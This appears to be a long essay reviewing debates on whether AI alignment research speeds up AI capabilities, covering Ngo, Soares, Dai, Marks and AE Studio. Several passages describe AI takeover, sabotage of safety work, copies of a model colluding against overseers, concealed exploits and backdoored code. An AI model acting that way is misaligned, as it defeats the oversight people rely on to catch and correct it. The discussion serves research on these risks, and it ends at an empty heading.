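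Ngo also describes how the meaning of "alignment research" broadened. Some researchers worked directly on how to control a superintelligence. Christiano worked on human feedback at OpenAI to prepare for their research, and Amodei worked on scaling partly to give people like Christiano better models to work with. Each project could be justified as serving alignment because it supported the one before it. People came to treat Christiano's preparatory work as a typical example of alignment research. Ngo says nobody publicly challenged Amodei's arguments, so people also came to see Amodei as a typical example of someone who cares about alignment, which helped him build Anthropic.

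This is a convincing description of a temptation, but Ngo is less reliable about whether particular people gave in to it. For example, researchers at the big companies argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than systems trained by reinforcement learning, then added a form of reinforcement learning, RLHF, to their language models. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But a person can fear systems that learn everything by trial and error and still accept a short stage of reinforcement learning at the end of training.

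Guessing someone's motives from the outcome can also go wrong. Ngo originally wrote in the essay that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even an influential paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. He withdrew the accusation after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and that Amodei may have opposed publishing it.

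A commenter named Lukas objected that Ngo has to address consequences, because the people he criticises mostly agree that speeding up AI is bad, other things being equal, but think the benefits of their work outweigh the harm. To show that they were wrong by their own standards, Ngo would have to say how large the harm was. Another commenter partly defended Ngo, arguing that people who promised to advance alignment relative to capabilities, and then mostly advanced capabilities, lose some credibility however things turn out.

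Ngo responded by proposing that when someone defends their work with a claim about a world that is very hard to assess, others should presume the claim is a rationalisation unless the person has shown real integrity, for example by criticising an employer. Lukas replied that he saw no great alternative to reasoning about such worlds, and that this norm would rule out too many good plans. The argument "I would have done it anyway" is easy to abuse. But any verdict on alignment research depends on a claim of this kind, so anyone who adopts Ngo's norm has to give up confident verdicts either way.

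### Choosing on behalf of many people

Instead of marginal reasoning, Ngo proposes that people assume they are choosing for a much wider group than themselves. He gives six reasons for this rule.

- Your choice sets a norm for the field.
- Other people will copy you.
- If you underestimate your influence, your actions matter more than you thought, so that is the worse mistake to make.
- Someone who is right about one important problem is more likely to be right about others, and so to have unusual influence.
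- People who think like you will tend to reach the same decision, even without any contact.
- Many people hold the moral view, associated with Kant, that you should act only in ways you could want everyone to act.

The rule matters most when people each justify their work by saying that one of the others would do it anyway. Suppose three laboratories could each release a persuasive chatbot, and each believes that if it waits, one of the others will release its own three months later. Each then estimates that its own release brings chatbots forward by only three months. If all three had waited, the next company might have needed two years, but none of them counts those two years. Ngo thinks something like this happened in 2022, when researchers who cared about alignment were deeply involved in building chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the people who would have done the work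 anyway were other alignment researchers.

The same reasoning weakens the argument that one person's spillover is a tiny share of a very large total. The share is tiny, but the total may be so large partly because many people have reasoned this way. Ngo compares them to investors who believe the market is a bubble and plan to sell just before it bursts. Each investor's plan depends on what the others do, but many of them have the same plan, and they make the bubble bigger while they wait.

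The budget argument mostly holds under this rule, because the rule multiplies the benefits of alignment work along with the harm. If a thousand people each add $1 million a year of alignment work, alignment spending rises sixfold, from $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion. If a sixfold rise matters equally on both sides, their spillover would cancel the benefit only if it also raised capability spending sixfold, by adding $3 trillion to $600 billion. That is $3,000 of capability spending for each dollar of alignment work, the same break-even as for one person. The group does worse under less favourable assumptions. If a percentage rise in capability spending does ten times as much harm as the same rise in alignment spending does good, the break-even is $300 for one person but only about $120 for the thousand.

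So the rule is a serious problem for anyone who says "my part is too small to matter" or "somebody else would have done it", but a less serious one for someone who compares the whole field's benefit with its harm.

The rule also doesn't define who belongs to the group. One commenter argued that if everyone who fears AI followed Ngo's advice and left the companies, people who don't fear it would still build it. Applied to all worried researchers at once, the rule might therefore favor their staying.

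Ngo still thinks the alignment problem is real and extremely important, but he no longer thinks anyone should promote the field as a whole. He favours research that aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people who have shown integrity.

### Credit for steps not taken

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, agrees with much of Ngo's diagnosis but doubts that people can follow the remedy. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed why language models were bad at long tasks. They thought that a model needed somewhere to write down its intermediate thoughts, as a person uses paper or a whiteboard, and that the right surrounding software would help a lot. The group didn't write up these ideas because they looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, and it got almost no credit for holding back. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued the ideas,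 it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money, at least until 2026.

Kulveit makes the same point about Daniel Kokotajlo, whom people admire for how he left OpenAI and then warned the public about it. If Kokotajlo had had the foresight to refuse the job, he would have had trouble getting anyone to notice him. Kulveit also thinks that rewards change what people believe as well as what they do. He expects most people who take the better-paid job to come to think it is harmless or even helpful, so he would rather change the rewards than ask for sacrifices.

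Ngo replied that a small group that did give credit for restraint would achieve more in the long run, and that he is writing for the few people who could start one. He may be right, but outsiders can't easily check a claim of restraint. As one commenter pointed out, anyone can say they decided not to do something.

Restraint can also achieve little when only one company shows it. According to a commenter who cites an interview with Amodei, Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but held it back for fear of speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT and won most of the public's attention.

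The problem affects the evidence as well as the incentives, because the alignment projects that turned into products are public, while the ideas that worried researchers kept to themselves are not. If those researchers would otherwise have worked in ordinary AI research and published freely, their silence is a benefit of the safety field that histories like Ngo's will mostly leave out. The benefit is probably modest, since other people soon found the ideas in Kulveit's example.

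### Counting the benefits of field-building

Field-building means bringing people, money and attention to AI safety. Critics who blame it for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count its effects broadly, including companies that other people chose to start and everything those companies went on to do, so they should count its benefits just as broadly. One benefit is a long public record of concern about AI, which politicians and journalists could turn to once the subject became urgent. One commenter on Ngo's essay added that without worried people at the top of AI companies, chief executives would not make statements about the danger, and campaigners who met a senator would look like complete outsiders.

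The demand for consistent accounting applies to defenders too. Another commenter accused people who say that speeding everything up makes AI safer of "a kind of accounting fraud", in which they take credit for their good effects but say their bad effects would have happened anyway. A safety-minded founder does this if she claims credit for her company's safety team but says that a rival would have built the same models.

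Nobody knows how to weigh a more alarmed public against two years of lost time, but it is easier to distinguish between kinds of field-building. A programme that trains people and sends them to companies where pay and promotion depend on building stronger models will probably speed up AI development, whatever its founders intended. A programme that sends them to outside evaluators, universities or governments, where their job is to find out what is going on and tell others, speeds it up much less.

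## The case that time and neglected problems matter more than the ratio

Doubling the alignment budget would be cheap, but that matters only if the extra money brings a solution closer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, thinks the hardest parts of the problem need decades of thought however many people work on them. Others think a lot of alignment work goes into problems companies would have to solve anyway. If either view is right, an alignment project can do harm even though thousands of times more is spent on capabilities.

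### A toy model of serial time

Soares objects to researchers who admit that their work advances capabilities but say it advances alignment more. He explains why with a toy model in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these into pieces that take one person five years each, and work on any number of them at once. The other 100 person-years form four pieces that take 25 years each and can't be finished any faster. The calendar time that such research needs is called serial time.

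Suppose four people start on the long pieces immediately, everyone else works on the short ones, and the four join them after 25 years if any short pieces remain. The finishing dates are then as follows.

| Researchers | Short pieces finished after | Long pieces finished after | Everything finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years | 25 years | 100 years |
| 20 | 50 years | 25 years | 50 years |
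| 40 | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| 80 | 15 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| 184 | 5 years | 25 years | 25 years |

Doubling the workforce from 20 to 40 saves 25 years. Doubling it again saves nothing, because the long pieces still take 25 years.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is enough time to finish the long pieces, which take 25 years. If a project brings AGI two years closer, only 24 years remain. Soares points out that alignment then fails, even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of short work.

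Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so in practice losing a year lowers the probability of success. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 50 years. A field of 40 researchers then has a 50% chance of finishing in time, and bringing AGI one year closer lowers this to 48%. Doubling the field to 80 doesn't raise the chance. For a field of 20, though, doubling raises it from zero to 50%, which would outweigh losing many years.

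So in the model, doubling can help until the long pieces set the finishing date. Soares believes the real field has reached that point, but this is his judgement and can't be confirmed from the model. He also says a more realistic version would need 1,800 people for ten years to do the short pieces, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. At that rate, finishing the short pieces within 25 years would take 720 people rather than 36, so a field of several hundred could still gain from growing.

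In the break-even model, Soares's argument changes *a*, the benefit of 1% more alignment spending. If the long pieces of research determine when alignment is finished, *a* is zero for short work, so any spillover into capabilities makes that work harmful. For long work, *a* depends mostly on whether somebody has started. Each year that nobody starts a 25-year piece delays its completion by a year, so paying the first person to work on it could be worth far more than adding a hundred people elsewhere.

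### Spillover measured in days

The importance of calendar time also weakens the claim that capability spending is too large for alignment work to affect. If companies spend $600 billion a year on AI, and that buys a year's progress, one day of progress costs about $1.6 billion. At a break-even *k* of 3,000, a $1 million alignment project can advance AI by as much as $3 billion of spending would, or a little under two days, before it does net harm. If capability spending were ten times as large, the break-even *k* would be 30,000, but a day of progress would also cost ten times as much, so the limit would still be a little under two days.

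A larger industry therefore makes some kinds of spillover less important, but not all. If an alignment team gives companies the equivalent of $10 million in free engineering, that help matters less as the industry grows. A training method that makes everyone's spending 1% more effective matters just as much, because its value grows with the industry and reaches $6 billion when the industry spends $600 billion.

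By the same calculation, a year's work by the whole alignment field, at $0.2 billion, breaks even if it brings AI one year closer. If *a* is a tenth of *b*, it breaks even at about five weeks. These limits are still fairly generous, so the budget argument can hold even when spillover is measured in time. But people can reasonably doubt the claim "less than five weeks a year", even though "less than a thousandth of the industry's spending" sounds obviously true.

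### Which alignment work needs serial time

Soares puts work that relies on observing today's systems near the short end, because many people can make observations at once. His clearest example is many researchers studying the first artificial mind with good tools for seeing inside it. He puts theoretical work at the long end, especially work that needs new concepts. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often builds on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation knows them well enough to see the problem and is young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many people join, and even 25 years seems fast to him.

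Soares uses this against capabilities researchers who say they are helping alignment by building something to study. He imagines one who promises to stop at the brink of AGI and expects the best minds in the world to turn to alignment then. Soares doubts that the world would stop, since other groups would make the same discoveries and companies are bad at keeping secrets. Even if the researcher is right about the new recruits, they would add many person-years of work but very few calendar years.

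One commenter objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, while engineering can absorb far more people, as wartime technology shows. Someone answered in the thread that engineering can absorb them only after somebody has worked out what to build, and that nobody yet knows how to align AGI even in principle. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks alignment needs a new theory, but it won't persuade people who expect improved versions of today's methods to be enough, because they think the engineering has already begun.

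Another commenter suggested that a practical craft of alignment might be good enough for roughly human-level AI, which could then help align its successors. If so, AI systems might do the long pieces of research, and work that would take humans 25 years might take much less time. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Sam Marks of Anthropic defended a similar plan, in which each generation of AI has to be safe and useful enough to help make the next one safe. Richard Ngo objected that a company following this plan has no reliable way to tell how close it is to losing control, so the plan can seem to be working until it fails. That is a serious weakness, but the plan gives short, practical work a value that it lacks in Soares's model.

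It can also be hard to tell the two kinds of work apart. A commenter pointed out that interpretability may include long serial tasks too, such as finding the right way to describe what goes on inside a language model. The commenter added that researchers can't begin some of these tasks without a capable enough model. For example, the individual filters in small networks trained to read handwritten digits make little sense to people, but most filters in large networks trained on photographs do make sense. Reaching capable models somewhat faster could then leave less serial time for theory but more for interpretability.

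Soares is fairly positive about agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed reasoners work, even though it might advance capabilities. The work takes time because its steps must be done in sequence, and few people in mainstream AI follow it. He also thinks its researchers are less likely to publish results that help companies. But he warns that if unusual research brings AGI closer at all, it will bring it much closer, because nobody else was about to make the same discovery. He expects agent foundations research to fail but would still like more people to try it.

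### Whether AGI needs serial time too

One reader asked whether building AGI has long pieces too. If it does, an alignment project that helps companies only with their short pieces won't bring AGI closer, and its *k* is near zero. The reader guessed that Soares would say AGI needs few long pieces or none, since companies might reach it by enlarging their existing systems. Soares's argument is strongest if alignment takes long stretches of thought and building AGI mostly takes money. Someone who believes AGI requires a new idea has much less reason to worry about alignment work that only makes current models cheaper or more pleasant to use.

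Another reader wanted Soares to say how much a lost year matters compared with other effects. This reader cared most about the time between people understanding roughly how AGI will work and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of it might be worth between 0.5% and 1% of the value of the future. Building systems near the limit of what is currently possible could lengthen this period by showing people earlier what they are dealing with. The reader also thought that persuading someone to start valuable work would do more good than persuading someone to stop mildly harmful work.

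Two people challenged the estimate. One expected companies to build superintelligence before anyone understood it, which would make the period negative. The other asked why research that brings the understanding forward wouldn't bring superintelligence forward just as much. Nobody in the thread gave a good answer, and without one it is hard to see why the research would lengthen the period.

### When twice as fast is still too slow

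Ruby, a LessWrong writer, comes to a similar conclusion without dividing the research into pieces. In rough notes, Ruby guessed that humanity could probably solve the technical alignment problem within 50 years but is on track to build lethally powerful AI in 5 to 15. If so, technical work would matter only if it made overall progress about ten times as fast, though a somewhat smaller speedup would be enough if AI were delayed. Doubling the speed would probably not be enough.

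At double speed, 50 years of work takes 25 years, which is ten years too late even if AI takes 15 years to arrive. A tenfold speed-up would meet the five-year deadline, and a little more than a threefold one would meet the 15-year deadline.

A tenfold speed-up might cost far more than ten times the present budget. If progress grows with the square root of the number of experts, as in the formula from the people behind the open letter, that speed-up would take 100 times as many experts. At the present cost per expert, alignment spending would rise from $0.2 billion to $20 billion a year, only about 3% of $600 billion. A defender of the budget argument could fairly say the world can afford this. But recruiting and training them would use up some of the 5 to 15 years, and if Soares is right about the long pieces, even that many experts couldn't finish in time.

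Ruby's conclusion also requires some confidence about the dates. Doubling the speed changes the outcome only if the remaining work would otherwise take between one and two times as long as the time available. With ten years left, it helps only if the work would otherwise take 10 to 20 years. Someone who is sure the work would take 50 years would expect no benefit. Someone with very little idea might think it equally likely to take 5 to 10 years, 10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80 or 80 to 160, and would then give doubling the speed a 20% chance of changing the outcome.

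The replies to Ruby suggest that this much uncertainty is reasonable. One commenter thought alignment might take only 5 to 10 years, because it needed large datasets about human values but no new insights. Another doubted that even 50 years would be enough without a way to increase human intelligence.

Delaying AI and speeding up alignment research can also work together. Suppose the research would take 50 years at its current speed, and AI would arrive in 15. If campaigners delay AI by 10 years and the research goes twice as fast, it finishes exactly on time, although neither change would have been enough alone. Ruby thinks that delays have to add up to decades, but that a short one is worth having if it gives people time to arrange a longer one.

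The break-even model treats every extra 1% of alignment spending as equally valuable, but in Ruby's picture *a* is close to zero until all efforts combined come near the required speed. The same reasoning lowers *b*, because losing a year does little harm if alignment research was going to be too late anyway, unless people could have used that year to arrange a slowdown. The argument therefore implies that a small increase in alignment research does little good, and that it does harm only if there is some hope of a long delay.

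Ruby would rather work on AI tools that make alignment research at least five times as fast, or on evidence that persuades people to slow down, such as demonstrations of deception or dangerous abilities. A commenter replied that these AI tools would probably help capabilities researchers too.

### Problems that companies can see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, gives a different reason to doubt that more alignment work always helps. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI until the problem seems solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders and policymakers will probably deploy the AI even if the problem remains unsolved. He adds that legibility is a matter of degree.

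A model that gives terrorists instructions for biological weapons, or says it wants to wipe out humanity, has a legible problem. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, because readers who don't see a problem tend to conclude that there isn't one. Dai's follow-up list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI to be competent at philosophy before anyone relies on it for safety research.

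Companies will work on legible problems anyway, because they can't release their products until those problems are solved. According to Dai, solving such a problem early removes a reason to delay release, and so leaves less time to work on illegible problems, which don't delay release themselves. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. A project can also become harmful partway through, so Dai thinks a team should consider moving to another problem once it has made everyone understand its current one, although institutions and careers tend to keep people where they are.

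In the break-even model, this lowers *a* and adds a new source of spillover. Suppose a $1 million project removes the last obstacle to deploying a dangerous system, which brings deployment forward by a month. A month of progress costs $50 billion at the industry's present spending, so *k* would be 50,000, far above even the most generous break-even value. Few projects will remove the last obstacle on their own, and most models that companies release aren't dangerous in this sense. But the example shows how an alignment result could do a lot of harm without making any model more capable.

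The argument depends on leaders waiting for solutions. A commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that his argument still applies to any problems that do delay deployment. That is true, but there may be few such problems, and a researcher may find it hard to tell whether she is working on one.

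Another reader was suspicious of any argument against improving something because others will respond badly to the improvement. Dai answered that the usual case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too soon or fails to secure it. The reader thought capabilities research was different because it builds the dangerous thing directly. The reader also thought Dai had missed a worse effect, which is that people often solve legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones harder, with RLHF as the main example.

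It also matters who finds a problem legible. One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* cited a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Shlegeris imagined a company about to deploy an extremely powerful AI, and asked how technical research done now could improve the company's alignment plan at that point. The commenter took this to mean working on problems that companies ignore today but will recognise shortly before deployment, so that solutions are ready in time. Many technical researchers could accept Dai's whole argument and continue their current work, because they believe the problems they work on are still illegible to the people who run AI companies.

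Dai himself raises an objection that he attributes to Paul Christiano. An illegible problem, such as supervising AI much more capable than people, may be impossible to solve without first learning to align current models. Dai would ask whether there are even less legible problems that are safer to work on. That is a reasonable question for someone choosing a career, but it doesn't answer Christiano's objection if solving the illegible problem does require aligning current models first.

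However, problems may be obscure because they aren't very important, and one critic feared that Dai's post would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. One reader reported caring slightly less about AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons after reading it. That would be a mistake if leaders turn out to be less careful than Dai assumes.

### Whether early progress gains any time

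In 2026 the LessWrong writer Raemon, commenting on *What just happened?*, combined Dai's distinction with the argument about calendar time. Raemon argued that companies will sooner or later have an alarming incident, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Executives and politicians will then notice the problem, and researchers will have real examples to study. Raemon thinks the time after such an incident will be about the same whether or not safety-minded people helped companies reach it sooner.

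For example, suppose the incident happens in year 6 if they help and in year 8 if they don't, and superintelligence arrives five years after the incident in both cases. The legible problems get five years of serious attention either way, but the illegible problems get 11 years in total if they help and 13 if they don't. Raemon accepts that most work on illegible problems may fail, but thinks that even a record of dead ends would be useful when the incident comes. Raemon expects commercially useful safety work to be "probably worse than useless" unless there is a specific argument to the contrary, such as one about overhang or company culture.

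This version counts benefits and costs over the same two years. Raemon claims that having an alignment method two years early adds almost nothing to safety but still brings AGI closer. If so, *a* in the break-even model is close to zero, but *k* is not.

Another commenter replied that the argument treats two different levels of legibility as the same. A problem can be clear enough for a company to put a team on it without being clear enough for the whole world to stop until somebody solves it. Only the second would guarantee enough time after the incident. If the legible problems need seven years of work and only five are available, doing two years of that work in advance could prevent a catastrophe.

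The reply greatly weakens Raemon's conclusion. Companies put people on problems that affect their products, but they also release products before those people have finished. How far *a* falls therefore depends on whether companies would have solved the problem properly and in time. If they wouldn't have, an early start by outsiders can matter a great deal.

The same commenter accepted a more modest version of the argument. The more legible a problem is, the more companies and governments will respond to it by investing or pausing, so one extra researcher will make less difference than she might expect. It could then be more valuable to improve that response by making risks easier to see and measure. The commenter therefore thought most technical staff at Anthropic would probably do a lot more good at an independent or government evaluator.

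## The case for alignment work that also makes AI more useful

Many alignment researchers accept that their work makes AI more useful and think it is worth doing anyway. A method that gets a model to do what people want usually also makes the model easier to sell. So a researcher who refuses to speed up AI at all has to give up most of the methods that might work.

### The cost of avoiding spillover

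In an early 2023 interview, Sam Altman said that progress on capabilities had helped OpenAI make its systems safer, and that safety work had also helped capabilities. Paul Christiano almost certainly wrote the long comment responding to him under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, since one reply mentions the commenter's early work on human feedback.

Christiano rejects the idea that smarter AI is safer AI. He worries mostly about systems that try to cause harm, and weak systems would not have killed everyone anyway. He cares about how safe a system is once it is capable enough to be dangerous, and reaching that point sooner doesn't help. He grants that smarter systems make fewer accidental mistakes, such as crashing a car or misreading a military crisis, but he thinks these are a small part of the danger.

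He also rejects the opposite view, that researchers should avoid any safety work that improves capabilities. He thinks they would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for "small delays in adoption", which he considers clearly a bad trade. His examples of such work are RLHF and robustness, the ability of a model to work reliably in conditions it wasn't trained for. Unreliability keeps companies from using AI for many jobs, so a robustness method that works in practice will make AI more valuable. The same is true of honesty, because a model that confidently states falsehoods is hard to sell.

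Christiano guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even an extra 10% of researchers working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, because the field is crowded and depends heavily on computing power. A 1% speedup brings AI nearly four days closer for each year of alignment work. In the break-even model, that work does net harm only if *a* is less than about a hundredth of *b*.

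He called this a rough estimate, and it leaves out investment. A small safety team that helps create a very popular product can attract investment far out of proportion to its share of the workforce. Christiano replied that ChatGPT caused so much excitement because OpenAI offered it free to everyone, while Anthropic had used a similar model for research without publicity. He would rather people objected to the publicity than to the research.

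One critic, whose position is close to that of Hendrycks and Mazeika, judged safety work by the ratio of safety progress to capability progress, but wanted researchers to follow a stricter rule in practice and aim for as little capability progress as possible. The critic argued that researchers face uncertainty, competition and strong incentives to fool themselves, so they would probably abuse a looser rule. Christiano answered that ten units of safety progress with one of capability progress are better than one unit of safety with none of capability, where each unit takes about the same labour to discover. He subtracts the harm from the benefit instead of dividing one by the other, so the ten units are better unless the one unit of capability does more harm than nine units of safety do good.

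Christiano does object to building bigger models in order to study safety problems sooner, because most of the early discoveries will be just as easy to make later and researchers tend to overvalue being first. He thinks safety-minded people have sped up AI almost entirely by building bigger models for this reason, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. He sees GPT-3 as a deliberate advance in capabilities by people who cared about safety, and thinks it had little to do with side effects of safety research. If he is right, the episode is a reason to distrust arguments for scaling, but only a weak reason to distrust work on robustness or honesty.

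A commenter on *What just happened?* asked what alignment researchers would do with any extra years they gained by holding back. If they avoid everything that might improve a model, they can't look closely at how models think or learn, and have to hope that theory alone will solve the problem. They would then need to persuade companies they had never worked with to use the answer. Soares would reply that theory is what needs the extra years, so the objection is stronger against people who expect experiments to matter most.

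### Marks asks about the benefits

Sam Marks of Anthropic defended this kind of work in a 2026 exchange with Richard Ngo. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that if those choices had made things worse, he should change what he works on. But he wasn't convinced that they had. Ngo listed many ways in which alignment research made AI more profitable. Marks accepted a lot of them, but objected that Ngo assumed, without arguing for it, that the benefits were close to zero.

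Marks thinks it is "basically inevitable" that progress on alignment will speed up commercial use. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and even a method designed for much deeper problems would probably make today's models behave better. If every successful alignment method would have this effect, we can't conclude from it that a particular method was a mistake. He adds that companies still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, and less on alignment.

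He also thinks that researchers have to study the simple methods before the ambitious ones. Ngo had criticised Christiano for working on RLHF when his real interest was in ideas such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Marks replied that if debate seemed to work and nobody had tried RLHF, researchers couldn't tell whether human ratings alone would have done as well. This is a good reason to try RLHF in an experiment, though nobody has to turn the result into a product.

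To show that alignment research may have achieved something, Marks describes three ways in which things could be worse.

- Current AI systems could cause a great deal of havoc, but mostly don't. Marks thinks this is largely because they refrain, with some help from safeguards.
- Models write out something close to their thoughts in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They might have reasoned in a form that nobody could read.
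- Models are of some use on tasks where nobody can easily check the answer, such as investigating another model's behaviour. They might have been brilliant at making money and useless for safety research.

Marks thinks all three advantages are probably due in large part to companies building AI from language models. If safety-minded researchers caused the move to language models, they deserve credit for these advantages and blame for the faster progress that came with them. If companies would have made the same move a little later anyway, both the credit and the blame are small. Alignment research most plausibly contributed to the first advantage, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. But companies that wanted to sell their models would have done some of this training even without alignment researchers.

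Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than people expected, but he attributes most of it to luck and is wary of anyone who concludes from a good outcome that the strategy was good. Marks accepts that there has been plenty of luck and thinks it is important to distinguish luck from good strategy. Neither offers a way to do so, and it would be hard to find one, because nobody can see how language models would have turned out if alignment researchers hadn't worked on them.

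### Using each model to align the next

Marks's view of the benefits depends on his plan to have each generation of AI help make the next one safe. The plan works if every system in the series meets two conditions:

1. It doesn't successfully take over.
2. It is useful enough to help people make sure that the next system also meets both conditions.

The reasons the first condition holds will change over time. Today's systems don't take over because they can't. Later, safety may depend on how well the world has protected its computers, what safeguards surround the model and whether the model tends to seek power. The second condition requires a system that doesn't sabotage the work and is good enough at it to help. Marks expects much of the necessary work to be hard to score, such as investigating an incident and writing an accurate report, and he works on scalable oversight partly to prepare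 for that.

On this plan, small improvements matter a lot because they compound over the series. If each of ten generations has an independent 95% chance of meeting both conditions, the whole series has about a 60% chance of success. If alignment work raises the chance for each generation to 96%, the chance for the series rises to about 66%. Another commenter pointed out that if AI systems will eventually do most of the alignment research, people's work could be a net positive even if it now adds more to capabilities than to alignment.

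Ngo's main objection is that a company can't tell how close it is to losing control. He would replace the first condition with a stricter one requiring that a system not gain more power for itself than humans gain by deploying it. That would at least give people something to watch before control is lost, although Ngo admits that control is hard to define.

Ngo compares the company to a British governor of India, who could rule a far larger population only as long as it stayed divided. A company may run many copies of one model, and these copies have more in common than the members of any human population. Ngo thinks Anthropic's method of giving Claude a strong, consistent character could make this worse, because copies with the same character can cooperate more reliably. If so, failures won't be independent, and the calculation with ten generations is too optimistic. A flaw that gets past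 the checks in one generation could also affect the help that people get with the next.

How serious this is depends on whether people can catch a model that is deceiving them. One commenter pointed to Anthropic's reports on tools for looking inside its models. In one case, an internal signal associated with concealed actions became active while a model wrote the line that set off an exploit. Another commenter offered to bet $90 against $10 that people will look back and agree that no technique of this period came close to tracking deception reliably. Both can be right, because a tool that sometimes catches deception improves the odds for each generation, as Marks wants, but can't give a company the assurance Ngo says it lacks.

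### The weapons engineer

Ngo compared the AI race to the years before the First World War, when leaders in each country had reasonable-sounding arguments for arming and together produced a disaster. Marks thought this applied to people who want their own company to win, but less clearly to himself. He suggested comparisons to a medic who wishes the war would stop and to an engineer who works on weapons targeting. The engineer hopes that more accurate weapons will kill fewer civilians, but knows they will also make the army more effective.

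To check his own motives, Marks asks whether he would be happy for every AI company to read his research. If he would, he probably isn't doing it just to help Anthropic win. He admits he has been publishing less. Some of the work is too dull to write up, and some reveals how Anthropic trains its models. Some would improve rival products, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. Ngo replies that a weapons engineer would have the same trouble publishing.

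Ngo liked the engineer comparison and extended it. He imagined a group that sees the war coming in 1905 and warns everyone how terrible modern weapons will be. The warnings inspire several governments to set up weapons laboratories. Some of the group's leaders join the laboratories to work on targeting, and the new weapons are so precise that they attract hundreds of billions of dollars. People who want to prevent the war soon go into targeting research by default. Ngo says the group is then dead as a movement, because nobody can tell which members are sincerely trying to prevent a catastrophe and which are rationalising or lying.

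The engineer's own, simpler question is whether better targeting saves civilian lives overall. If it halves the number of civilians killed in each strike, but the army then makes three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. If the army would have made those strikes anyway, the engineer has saved lives. Marks and Ngo disagree partly about which case is closer to AI, and partly about whether someone paid by the army can be trusted to judge. Ngo's story is mainly about whether that person can be trusted, and it doesn't show that Marks is wrong about which case is closer to AI.

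### When alignment pays for itself

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, goes further than Marks and treats the commercial benefit as an advantage. The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Most people hope to make it small, but AE Studio wants to make it negative, so that a company loses out if it doesn't align its models.

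AE Studio reasons that companies will build more powerful AI whatever alignment researchers prefer. Companies will adopt an alignment method out of self-interest if it improves performance, but would need goodwill to adopt one that has no effect on performance. In the best case AE Studio can imagine, a method removes the risk of extinction and also improves AI so much that nobody can compete without it. The alignment researchers it surveyed mostly rejected the idea that capabilities and alignment work are mutually exclusive, but they greatly overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work.

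AE Studio's main example is RLHF. The leading companies all use it, probably because customers like the results rather than because the companies fear a catastrophe. AE Studio admits that the method is far from perfect and probably won't work on much more capable systems.

Another example is process supervision, which rewards a model for each step of its written reasoning instead of only for its final answer. AE Studio cited OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasoned better than its predecessors and did four times as well on a difficult test of resistance to prompts meant to bypass its safeguards. But a commenter noted that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it used process supervision for o1, so the result is weak evidence for the method.

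AE Studio is most excited about a third idea, which is more speculative and so far mostly a hope. It wants to build systems that consider other people's interests as part of how they make decisions, much as empathy leads humans to do. Such systems might cooperate better and be less likely to harm anyone.

Today's chatbots are weaker evidence than they seem that alignment work makes AI more useful, because "useful" and "aligned" currently mean almost the same thing, and a model that ignores its instructions is neither. One commenter's example of a real alignment tax was an untrained model that sometimes wrote excellent code with hidden back doors, compared with a trained one that reliably wrote honest code at a beginner's level. Another commenter noted that RLHF rewards models both for being helpful and for avoiding harm. If developers rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be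 at least as capable, and users often complain about refusals. Training for helpfulness may make models useful enough to justify the effort, while training for harmlessness still makes them somewhat less useful.

Alignment work that improves current products may not make it cheaper to align the first system that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose alignment makes every product more profitable for ten years. In the eleventh year, a company could build a dangerous system for $10 billion, while a safe one with the same abilities would cost $30 billion. The alignment tax would then be $20 billion at the only time when people's survival depends on it. The earlier work would have done nothing to reduce that tax unless the same methods still worked. AE Studio accepted this point when a commenter raised it, and replied that this is why it wants methods powerful enough to make the safe system the easier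 one to build.

Companies adopt a method with a negative tax because it improves their products, but that same improvement spills over into capabilities. The method can still be a net positive. If one careless company is enough to cause a catastrophe, a method that every company uses may do far more good than a better one that only the careful companies use. But this holds only if the method reduces the danger from powerful systems. A method that only makes chatbots more pleasant has the same spillover and does little for safety.

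### Using up the overhang

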